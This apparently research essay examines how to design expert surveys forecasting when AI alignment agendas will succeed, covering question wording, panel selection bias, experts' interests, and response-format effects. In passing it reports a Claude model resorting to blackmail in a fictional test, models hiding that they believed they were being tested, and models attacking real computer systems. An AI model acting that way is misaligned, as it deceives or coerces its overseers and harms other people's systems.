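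Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of panelists is not a probability. Two forecasters would both answer 30% if one was 51% sure that 30% of panelists would choose a scenario and the other was 99% sure. She compared the survey's question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about 0%.

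Another critic on the same forum found three different questions in the report:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute had asked the third question, described the second in a footnote, and reported the answers as if it had asked the first. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if rapid progress happens, and a 20% chance of picking it by mistake if it doesn't. The expert's answer to the second question, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid", is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361, or 36%, though the expert still thinks rapid progress is 23% likely.

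For the third question, the critic imagined a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it were not. The best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the institute used, the forecaster should give the mean, and under absolute error the median. The critic gave these as 20 panelists (35%) and 11 (20%), but the figures don't quite follow. The mean is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37%, and the median is 13, or 23%. The published answers fit 51 and 11 panelists, which are 90% and 20% of 57, so the critic probably changed the inputs without redoing the sum. The argument survives the correction, since one belief still gives two quite different answers. (That the second equals the expert's original 23% is a coincidence.)

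The institute's researchers defended the design by arguing that nobody will be able to say objectively in 2030 which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score forecasts and reward accuracy. They also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any single member's. Even if a panelist would say "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of what his colleagues will say is still useful. The researchers said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings.

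The institute nevertheless corrected the wording by early December 2025. Its report and post now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

Being able to score a forecast is an advantage, but it helps little if forecasters misunderstand the question. One forecaster on the panel, who had cited the result in an argument with Bouchard, admitted that he had misread it. I think the second critic is right that a survey should first ask for the expert's own probability, even though nobody can score it, and then ask separately what the panel will say.

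The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this confusion in its 2026 question about AGI by asking how likely a majority of the panel was to agree. A majority either agrees or doesn't, so the answer is a probability, though it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

### The conditions a question must fix

A criterion defines what has to happen, but the date also depends on how hard people try. OpenAI promised its alignment effort 20% of its computing power over four years (Virtualization Review, 2023). Anyone forecasting whether that effort would succeed by mid-2027 had to guess whether the problem was solvable, whether the company would provide the promised computing power, and whether its staff would stay. Leike has since moved to Anthropic. Greenblatt makes the same point about AI risk in general, which he calls "very elastic to how much people try". According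 to Transformer, he thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

A question can hold most of this steady with a short preamble:

> Assume that until the criterion is met, yearly spending on the agenda, adjusted for inflation, and the number of full-time researchers both stay between half and twice their 2026 levels. Assume also that no law or agreement prevents developers, for more than six months, from training more capable models.

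Money and staff need separate limits because a field can receive money faster than it can train people. The assumption about a pause matters because a pause could make the date earlier or later. Researchers would have more time before superintelligence, but they would have to work without stronger AI assistants and newer models to study.

Help from AI is the hardest condition to specify. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), Carlsmith called the safe automation of alignment research the key question for solving alignment. By the end of that year, according to Leike, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

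Organisers can ask for the same forecast under two or more scenarios. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters made predictions about faster AI progress and its social effects under several hypothetical scenarios. For a question about oversight, one scenario might limit researchers to the AI systems on sale in December 2026, and another might give them agents that can complete a month-long research project unaided.

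Suppose two experts agree that oversight has a 50% chance of meeting its criterion by 2035 with such agents and a 10% chance without them. One gives the agents a 70% chance of arriving in time to help, and the other gives them 30%. Their overall forecasts are 38% and 22%, and the difference comes entirely from their views on when the agents will arrive. A reader who saw only the overall forecasts would probably think the experts disagreed about the research agenda.

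Conditions in a question can also mislead, because experts draw inferences from them. *Safety timelines* attributed to the researcher Rohin Shah an estimate of a 30% risk of doom if developers build AGI using debate. Shah replied that his estimate was for a much more specific scenario, for which he would now say perhaps 50%. If told only that developers had built AGI using debate, he would infer that they had at least used some alignment technique, but also that they had found nothing better, probably because time was short. He might then put the risk at 10%.

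An expert told that an agenda's budget has tripled may raise their forecast because they infer that early results were good. A funder who wants to know what the money itself would achieve should give a reason for the increase that is unrelated to the agenda's results, such as a foundation picking the agenda by lottery.

Every added condition makes it less likely that a forecast can be scored, because a conditional forecast is void if any of its conditions fails. If four independent conditions each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 24%. It is better to specify only the few conditions that would change the predicted date most, set generous limits for them, and ask the experts how likely each one is to hold.

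### Allowing for never

Some researchers think certain versions of the alignment problem have no solution, and they can't say so if a question accepts only a year as an answer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values are too contested and changeable to define a single target, and that even with a fixed target nobody could guarantee that an AI system would meet it in every situation. Part of the argument is mathematical. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and a finite number of tests can't certify behaviour in an unlimited range of situations. Near-perfection might not be enough either, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

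These results are weaker than the title suggests because they concern the worst case. Großmann accepts that they don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. He also argues that a rival proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would give quantitative safety guarantees that depend on its model of the world being accurate. An expert fully convinced by his case could therefore give a universal guarantee of alignment almost no chance and still give the hidden-aims test above a 90% chance. The probability that alignment is never solved depends on the criterion for solving it, so organisers need to ask for that probability again whenever they change the criterion.

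The simplest way to include it is to split the forecast into two parts. Let *q* be the probability that the agenda ever meets its criterion, and let *G(t)* be the probability that it does so by time *t*, supposing that it does so at all. The probability of success by time *t* is then

*F(t) = q · G(t)*

The curve levels off at *q*, so the probability of never is 1 − *q*.

LEAP's AGI question has this form, except that its first part stops at 2100. Multiplying the median expert's conditional chances of 25%, 50% and 75% by *q* = 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when *G* reaches 62.5%. If the curve rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057, some seven years after the reported median of 2050. These figures are medians across the panel, so the results only approximate any one expert's view. The remaining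 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never", and it would help to separate the two in a study of an alignment agenda.

It also helps to ask why an agenda might never succeed. Its goal may be impossible, its researchers may give up, or developers may switch to a kind of AI the agenda doesn't apply to. More money could keep researchers from giving up, but it couldn't make an impossible goal possible. Assuming steady funding rules out some of the reasons researchers might give up, so experts should estimate *q* under the same assumptions as the dates.

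## Choosing the panel and allowing for its members' interests

Even a well-worded question gets a misleading answer if the organisers put it to an unrepresentative group. Four stages of selection determine whose forecasts a study collects: people choose an agenda to work on, some later leave it, organisers invite some of those who remain, and some of those invited reply.

Each stage of forming a panel probably favours people who expect the agenda to succeed. Few researchers spend years on an approach they think is hopeless, and those who lose faith in it tend to move on. Organisers find names in recent publications and then ask those people for more names, so they are likely to miss researchers who have left. Even if invited, someone who gave up on debate as an alignment method in 2023 has little reason to spend two hours in 2026 forecasting when it will work.

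The effects of the filters multiply. Suppose that the people who understand an approach well enough to judge it are evenly split between optimists and pessimists, and that an optimist is twice as likely to get through each of the four filters. The panel will then have sixteen optimists for every pessimist. If an optimist is only 1.5 times as likely to get through each filter, the ratio will still be about five to one. Even if every member answers honestly, the panel's answers will misrepresent informed opinion.

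Departures are the hardest of these to notice, because people who have left don't appear on lists of current researchers. Some leave an approach without changing jobs. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, for example, gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering but still work on interpretability. A panel made up only of people trying to reverse-engineer whole models would leave out some of the best-informed doubters, who would be included in a panel of "interpretability researchers".

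Organisers have little choice of whom to invite when an agenda is small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on that agenda, which studies whether different minds come to use the same concepts. A panel of ten proponents might be the whole field. Low response rates also limit panels drawn from larger fields. Field's survey and the IAPS survey each got replies from only about a tenth of the people contacted.

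### Two panels and their dates for AGI

Forecasts of AGI give some idea of how much the choice of panel can matter, because several groups have answered similar questions. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Two months later the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel its own question.

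| | AI safety leaders | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must be able to do | Fully automate more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Cost | Less than human workers | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides | Not specified | More than half of the panel |
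| Condition | None | AGI exists before 2100 |
| Median year | 2033 | 2050 |

The published medians are seventeen years apart. Removing LEAP's condition moves its median to about 2057, as calculated earlier, and widens the gap to about twenty-four years.

How much of this gap comes from the definitions is hard to tell. Including physical jobs made the leaders' dates later. One respondent would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. On the other hand, LEAP's definition requires AGI to beat strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it has. Still, the definitions would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole gap. Three quarters of the leaders thought AGI would be more likely than not by 2036. The median LEAP expert gave it only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives before 2100.

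Selection is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, and those who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a summit. The same panel could therefore be too hopeful about its own agenda and expect AGI too soon. Both errors would affect its answer when asked whether alignment will be solved before AGI.

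Critics also questioned whom the leaders' survey represented. One argued that the organisers had chosen people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which he thought covered perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. They had then recommended essays by central members of that cluster before polling the group. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who believe in it. But he thought that many respondents had answered before reading the essays, and said that attendees' votes soon replaced the organisers' recommendations.

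Another critic named five groups that he thought the cluster left out, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause and people close to Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic was more worried about averaging the views of a few influential thinkers with those of many people who were not influential. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. Organisers of an alignment panel could easily adopt this check, and readers would learn more from it than from a count of institutions, because ten institutions can all send people with the same view.

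### How employers affect forecasts

Energy researchers have the best data on how forecasts vary with where experts work. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) pooled 16 studies in which 169 experts forecast the cost of five energy technologies in 2030. Each expert gave a best case, a median and a worst case. The paper measured uncertainty as the gap between the worst and best cases, divided by the median. It then compared academics, government experts and industry experts, allowing for differences in technology, research funding and survey method.

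Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than those of industry experts. If an industry expert expected a cost of 10 cents and gave a range of 6 to 14, a typical academic with the same median would have given roughly 5.5 to 14.5. The difference came mostly from nuclear power. (One sentence in the paper describes nuclear academics as *less* uncertain than industry experts, but this contradicts its own results.)

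The best cases are more interesting for a study of alignment because the direction of the difference depended on the technology. Academics were more optimistic than people in industry about nuclear power and carbon capture but more pessimistic about biofuels. For solar power, affiliation made no appreciable difference, and Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues, in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, likewise found no effect on central estimates.

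So a simple rule such as "add five years to whatever industry says" would have made some of these forecasts worse. Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern well, since nuclear companies have as much reason as anyone to promise cheap reactors. Nemet and colleagues suggest that experts draw on whatever experience comes to mind most easily, which differs between industry and universities. They recommend a mixed panel because nobody can predict which differences will matter. Their data can't show which group was right, because the forecasts are for costs in 2030.

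The alignment equivalent would be a panel with people from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much computing power their colleagues actually get. Academics may know better how often promising methods fail outside the laboratory where they were invented.

### Reasons to sound hopeful or alarmed

Experts may also shade their answers because of how those answers could affect them or their work. A researcher who tells a funder that an agenda needs twenty years may lose the grant to someone who says five. A team leader may give an optimistic forecast to keep staff motivated. Anyone who has publicly predicted a date will find it awkward to give a later one in a survey.

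These pressures can affect what experts say even when they are sincere. Fortune (2026) noted that Amodei's essay on the dangers of advanced AI also worked as marketing for Anthropic, because businesses want the reliability and control that the company's safety work provides. The magazine did not think this made him insincere. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said "it's so easy to convince yourself of all kinds of things" that you have an incentive to believe, so he wanted independent auditors to check his own team's results.

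Some optimism may be useful. In *The Research Optimist's Defense*, Benjamin and Kimmelman consider five defences of unrealistic optimism among clinical researchers, including that it does good. Perhaps nobody would start a difficult project if they saw its chances realistically. But a funder comparing agendas needs a realistic view, even if the researchers are better off without one.

Experts also have reasons to sound alarmed, because concern about AI brings attention and money to the whole safety field. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on a well-known exercise in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. This person said the exercise was meant to produce results visceral enough to make the risk real to policymakers. That aim affected what the team chose to demonstrate, though the demonstration could be entirely accurate. But a researcher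 who wants policymakers to act may be similarly tempted to give an alarming answer when surveyed about how soon AGI will arrive.

Together, these incentives encourage experts to answer that AGI is close, the problem is serious, other approaches will probably fail, and their own could work in time with enough support. These answers may also be true. Organisers can look for this combination only if they ask each expert about more than one agenda.

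The leaders' survey gives some evidence that people in the field don't ask for more resources for every kind of AI safety work. When respondents chose up to three fields that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. They also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Many respondents presumably worked in other areas, so these answers don't show that technical researchers voted against their own interests.

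### Three public dates from agenda leaders

Leaders of alignment agendas have occasionally publicly given dates for their work. Three of these dates were given long enough ago to compare with at least some of what followed.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a goal "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed. Leike explained on the AXRP podcast that the team wanted a date that was ambitious, felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. The four-year target was therefore partly a forecast and partly a judgment about when the world would need the answer.

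Leike also gave milestones. By mid-2025 the team should have a good idea of which techniques would work, and by mid-2026 it should have mostly finished building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It would then use that system to solve the rest of the problem. He added that the project might take longer if models were not capable enough, and that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

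The team did not last long enough to do so, because OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work, the team never received anything close to the promised computing power and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of these sources said that nobody had told the team whether 20% meant a fifth of the total each year or a fifth spread over four years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

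The technical forecast has done better than the organisation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the Anthropic agents mentioned earlier on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. This is a substantial part of what Leike expected by mid-2026, though it happened at Anthropic and only on failures that benchmarks can measure. The deadline for his original goal is July 2027. Even if it passes without success, anyone who bet against the goal because they thought the methods were impossible will have been partly wrong about the reason.

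In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei of Anthropic gave different dates for a goal and a forecast. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was that interpretability, on its current path, would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. He said he would bet strongly in favour of that. A study that recorded only the goal would have dated his forecast three to eight years too early.

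In the same essay, Amodei asked researchers to join the field, advertised jobs at Anthropic, and said that the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He also argued for export controls on chips, partly because they would give interpretability more time. He therefore had several reasons to favor a date that was close enough to be exciting but not so close that help was unnecessary, though this doesn't show that his actual estimate was different.

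Anthropic has made progress since. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a second copy's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors discover cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that the team was also using interpretability to investigate why models had attacked real computer systems.

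It is unclear whether this counts as being on schedule, because Amodei did not define his terms. "Reliably" could mean 80% or 99.9% of the time, nobody has a complete list of model problems from which to calculate "most", and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Having a stake in an agenda evidently doesn't stop everyone from lowering their expectations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an interpretability researcher publicly rejected the hope of very high reliability and criticised an argument like Amodei's, stressing that he had once believed it himself.

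**John Wentworth** is an independent researcher who works on natural abstractions. In *The Plan* (December 2021), he gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time, and his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 10 to 15 years. He expected to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and expected the field to have a workable set of questions and tools in about five years, around the end of 2026. He said the five-year figure was partly a gut feeling.

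Wentworth has since published updates most years, which makes his forecasts unusually easy to follow. His route changed somewhat over that time. In 2021, the second step was to build an AI that learned human values. A commenter on *The Plan* (2022) described values as something the plan had *previously* involved. By *The Plan* (2023), the step was to search the AI's internal concepts for a good target and then point the AI at it. Wentworth called this his "median happy trajectory", meaning a typical route among those that end well, not a median forecast.

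Four years into Wentworth's five-year forecast, *The Plan* (2025) described one rigorous foothold, a mathematical account of which information different observers will find useful. The next foothold was "wide open", and the update gave no date for it. How a neural network represents the structure of its surroundings also remained unsolved, although Wentworth had expected the field to mature partly by measuring this. A commenter complained that the progress didn't match how close Wentworth had said he was. The forecast looks too early, but he had a small team and no company to promote, so commercial motives are an unlikely explanation. The ordinary tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take is a more likely one.

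None of the three dates is a clean test of whether agenda leaders are biased. Two are goals, and only Wentworth gave anything like a probability that his approach would work in time. The dates are also well known because they were bold, so a list like this would miss a researcher who privately told a funder "perhaps 2045".

### Investigators forecasting their own trials

A much larger sample comes from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials and asked how likely their own trial was to do each of three things: find a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, recruit the planned number of patients, and finish by the registered date. They then waited for the outcomes.

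| Event | Trials checked | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| On-time completion | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators' forecasts were by far the least accurate on completion dates. Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.25 on results, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on completion dates. A funder would have predicted completion dates better by always answering 50%, and better still by using the rate at which similar trials had finished on time, which scored 0.14.

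The investigators had some ability to predict which trials would work. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability of a positive result about 75% of the time. For on-time completion the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. Insiders' *rankings* of scientific prospects may therefore deserve more trust than their probabilities, which may in turn deserve more trust than their predicted dates.

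Only 16.7% of those invited took part. Benjamin and colleagues compared the participants with a random sample of 100 invitees who had not taken part, and found similar publication records and mostly similar trials. Alignment surveys could usefully run the same check, though it can't show whether non-participants were more pessimistic.

It is also unclear how much of the investigators' optimism came from their stake in the trials. They were not paid for accuracy, may have felt they ought to sound confident about their own trials, and spent at most a few minutes on the survey. The study did not compare their forecasts with independent experts' forecasts for the same trials. An earlier study of neurologists did make that comparison and found that people helping to run the trials were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were. If that holds more generally, replacing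 insiders with outside specialists would remove less of the error than critics of insiders expect.

### What insiders know

Proponents can reasonably reply that they know the agenda better than anyone else. They know which failed experiments were never published, which obstacle everyone is stuck on and whether a recent result is as good as it looks. Most respondents in Field's survey had at most heard of scalable oversight. Averaging in forecasts from people like them might dilute any bias the proponents have, but those forecasts would almost certainly be uninformed.

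The clinical trials suggest that this reply is right about the content of research but weaker on completion dates. Predicting a completion date depends on predicting recruitment, budgets, staffing and interruptions, and knowing the science well doesn't help much with these. Similarly, the leaders of OpenAI's team could judge the research better than almost any outsider, but the team's fate depended on who received computing power and on a conflict between the chief executive and the board.

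Organisers can use both proponents' and outsiders' knowledge by first asking proponents which steps remain, what could block each one and which results would change their minds. They can then ask everyone, including people outside the agenda, how long those steps will take. The outsiders should include technically competent sceptics and, where possible, people who used to work on the agenda. Former members know the work first-hand and have less reason to defend it, though some will have left on bad terms. Inviting them is the most direct way to correct for the bias that arises because people who doubt an agenda are more likely to leave it.

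### Reducing the effect of interests

The easiest remedy is to ask panellists to declare their interests. A useful declaration would cover their employer, shares, grants, years spent on the agenda and any forecast date they have already announced. Readers could then see whether the forecast changes when they leave out everyone with money or reputation at risk. In a small field, however, nearly everyone who understands an agenda will have something to declare, so excluding them all would leave almost nobody.

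Panellists may also not report what they believe, and anonymity helps with this. Kahn wrote that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing it. A former employee in that position could hardly have said in a survey, under their own name, that the company's alignment work was failing. Organisers should know who each panellist is, to check their expertise and stakes, but publish answers without names. Anonymity is hard to preserve when an agenda has eight researchers, because colleagues may recognise someone's reasoning. It also doesn't help when panellists have convinced themselves of a view that suits their interests.

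Asking every expert to rate rival agendas can reveal favouritism that a single question hides. Imagine a panel drawn equally from interpretability and scalable oversight, with these average forecasts of success by 2035:

| | Interpretability | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 50% | 30% |
| Oversight researchers | 30% | 50% |

If interpretability researchers and oversight researchers each give their own agenda a 50% chance of success and the other group's 30%, each group favours its own agenda by 20 points. If the interpretability researchers instead gave both agendas 50% and the oversight researchers gave both 30%, the groups would differ in general optimism, with no sign of favouritism. Organisers who asked each group only about its own agenda would see two answers of 50% in the first case and miss the disagreement. The 20-point gap could come from selection,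 motive or better knowledge, so organisers should investigate it before subtracting it.

Outside forecasters have no career invested in an agenda, but they don't always give later dates. On the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The median superforecaster also expected AI to succeed 80% of the time by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Outsiders need good briefing material, and if only proponents write it, the outsiders will inherit some of the panel's original bias.

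Paying for accuracy gives experts a reason to report what they think, but the payment is usually tiny compared with their other interests. Suppose organisers measure squared error, as in the clinical-trial study, and pay $1,000 times one minus that error. An expert who believes that an agenda has a 30% chance of success but reports 60% loses $90 on average by exaggerating. That loss would matter little to a laboratory director hoping for a $10 million grant, especially if the payment arrives in 2035. Payment should work better for panellists without a large stake and for questions that resolve within a year or two.

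## Wording the question about time

A change of wording can move a group's forecast date by decades, even if the event, the panel and the evidence stay the same. Organisers mostly ask about time in one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, experts give the probability that the event will have happened by each of several listed years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they are given several probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and for each one they name the year by which they think the event is that likely to have happened.

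Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) note in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the two formats are logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on the curve of probability over time. An expert who names 2036 as the year by which success has a 50% chance must, to be consistent, answer 50% when asked for the chance of success by 2036.

The equivalence also holds for a group's medians. If half the experts name 2036 or earlier as their 50% year, those same experts must give at least a 50% probability of success by 2036, so the group's median probability for that date is also 50%. Organisers can therefore give each format to a random half of the panel and compare the medians, and any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

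### What happened when AI researchers got different formats

AI Impacts made this comparison in its surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives median answers for several horizons that both formats happened to cover:

| When AI could do the work of | Years ahead | Chance, fixed-probabilities group | Chance, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
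| A truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| A retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| A surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| An AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Humans at all tasks | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-years group gave lower probabilities, which imply later dates, in every row except the first. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern when it tested the questions on paid online workers.

In 2023, forecasts of the time until human-level AI differed by a factor of two between the two formats. Grace and colleagues defined human-level AI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They report a 50% chance of it within 17 years (by about 2040) for the fixed-probabilities group and within 34 years (by about 2057) for the fixed-years group. Their headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups.

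Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They say the fixed-probabilities format made the forecast time to human-level AI 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a log scale, so it implies a reduction of about 43%. They also warn that the result would not survive a correction for the number of factors they tested.

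Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI would have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the formats in median forecasts. But the researchers' later forecasts still differed in the usual direction. Their median year for a 90% chance was 2100, while those asked how likely it was by 2100 gave a median of 70%. The fixed-probabilities version didn't allow the answer "never", so people who would have chosen it may have had to make up a year.

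Repeating the same wording can still reveal a change of opinion. In 2023, even the fixed-years group's estimate of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years from both formats combined, so AI researchers had clearly moved towards earlier dates. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents again, the fixed-years answers had changed significantly (p = 0.03) but the fixed-probabilities answers had not (p = 0.86).

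### Why the formats might disagree

One plausible cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is available and adjust too little. In the best-known experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

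Anchoring can also affect time estimates. Cornelius König found in 2005 that asking people whether a task would take more or less than a given time pulled their own estimates towards that time. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir argued in 2009 that people judging times and distances also anchor on the "here" and "now", anchors that require no number from the questioner.

Anchoring on the present would produce the pattern in the AI surveys. An expert asked for a year may start from today and not move far enough forward, which makes the date too early. An expert asked for a probability may start near zero, because the event hasn't happened yet, and not move far enough up, which makes the probability too low and the implied date too late. The AI surveys did not test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

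Misunderstanding could also explain some of the gap. In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded answers from about 200 people whose probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible for the chance that something has happened *by* a given year. Others may have made the same mistake undetected. Suppose a researcher believes the chances are 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 50, but reports the chance for each period separately. The answers would be 20%, 30% and 30%. They never fall, so they pass the check, and the organisers record a 30% chance within 50 years instead of 80%.

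### All tasks or all occupations

An even larger gap appeared when AI Impacts changed the event slightly. In 2023, some respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for all tasks. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Yet the two dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys.

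Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons:

- Respondents may think tasks and occupations are less closely connected than they seem.
- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The occupations group had already answered other questions. They had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to go and dated that too.

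The earlier questions could easily have affected the answers, because someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably be more cautious about automating all of them. Even so, the answers were inconsistent. In 2016 the median respondent expected an even chance of automating the hardest job within 100 years, and of automating all jobs, including that one, within 90.

The size of the gap also depended on the question format. In the 2016 fixed-probabilities group, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all occupations. In the fixed-years group, the median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations, a thousandfold difference.

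The wording, the preceding questions and the stated assumption all changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A cleaner experiment would ask a random half of the occupations group the final question without the preceding ones.

### Effects that may carry over from other judgments

Experiments with random assignment have shown that AI forecasts depend on the question format and on the occupations questions taken together. The evidence for other wording effects comes mostly from judgments on other topics, so an alignment study should treat them as risks to check.

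**Listed years.** Respondents may infer from a list such as 2028, 2030 and 2032 that the organisers expect success soon, and from 2040, 2070 and 2100 that they don't. In the 2016 AI survey, the fixed-years questions about specific achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel, listed 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang and colleagues listed 1, 5 and 10 years instead, and 13 of 18 forecasts moved earlier, the one for the novel by about 25 years. But they also changed the event from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", and AI had made three years of progress, so the new list may have contributed a lot to the shift or nothing.

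Lists of scenarios raise the same worry. Bouchard objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios in the LEAP survey required a lot of progress by 2030, which could anchor panelists on fast progress. One of the survey's researchers replied that LEAP includes its own framing tests and would publish more about them. Neither side could measure the effect without a second version of the question.

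Example probabilities can greatly change people's estimates when the true answer might be very small. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues note that these were members of the public and that AI researchers may be less easily swayed. Still, an organiser asking about success within a year or two should leave such examples out or test their effect.

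**Calendar dates and durations.** Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) asked respondents to pick a calendar year or tick a box marked "never". AI Impacts asks for a number of years from now. No one has compared the two wordings in a randomised experiment on AI forecasts, and the surveys differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of wording. In experiments on money, people are more willing to wait for a larger sum when they are shown the date it will arrive than when they are shown the length of the delay, so the wording can affect how far off a time feels. Some of AI Impacts' respondents also typed a year such as 2033 when they should have typed 10, and the organisers had to convert their answers.

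AI Impacts asks about the earliest dates first. The form published by AI Impacts (2022), for example, asks how many years until there is a small chance of an event, then a roughly even chance, then a high chance. If respondents anchor on their first answer, this order would keep their later dates too close to it. Reversing the order for a random half of the panel would test that.

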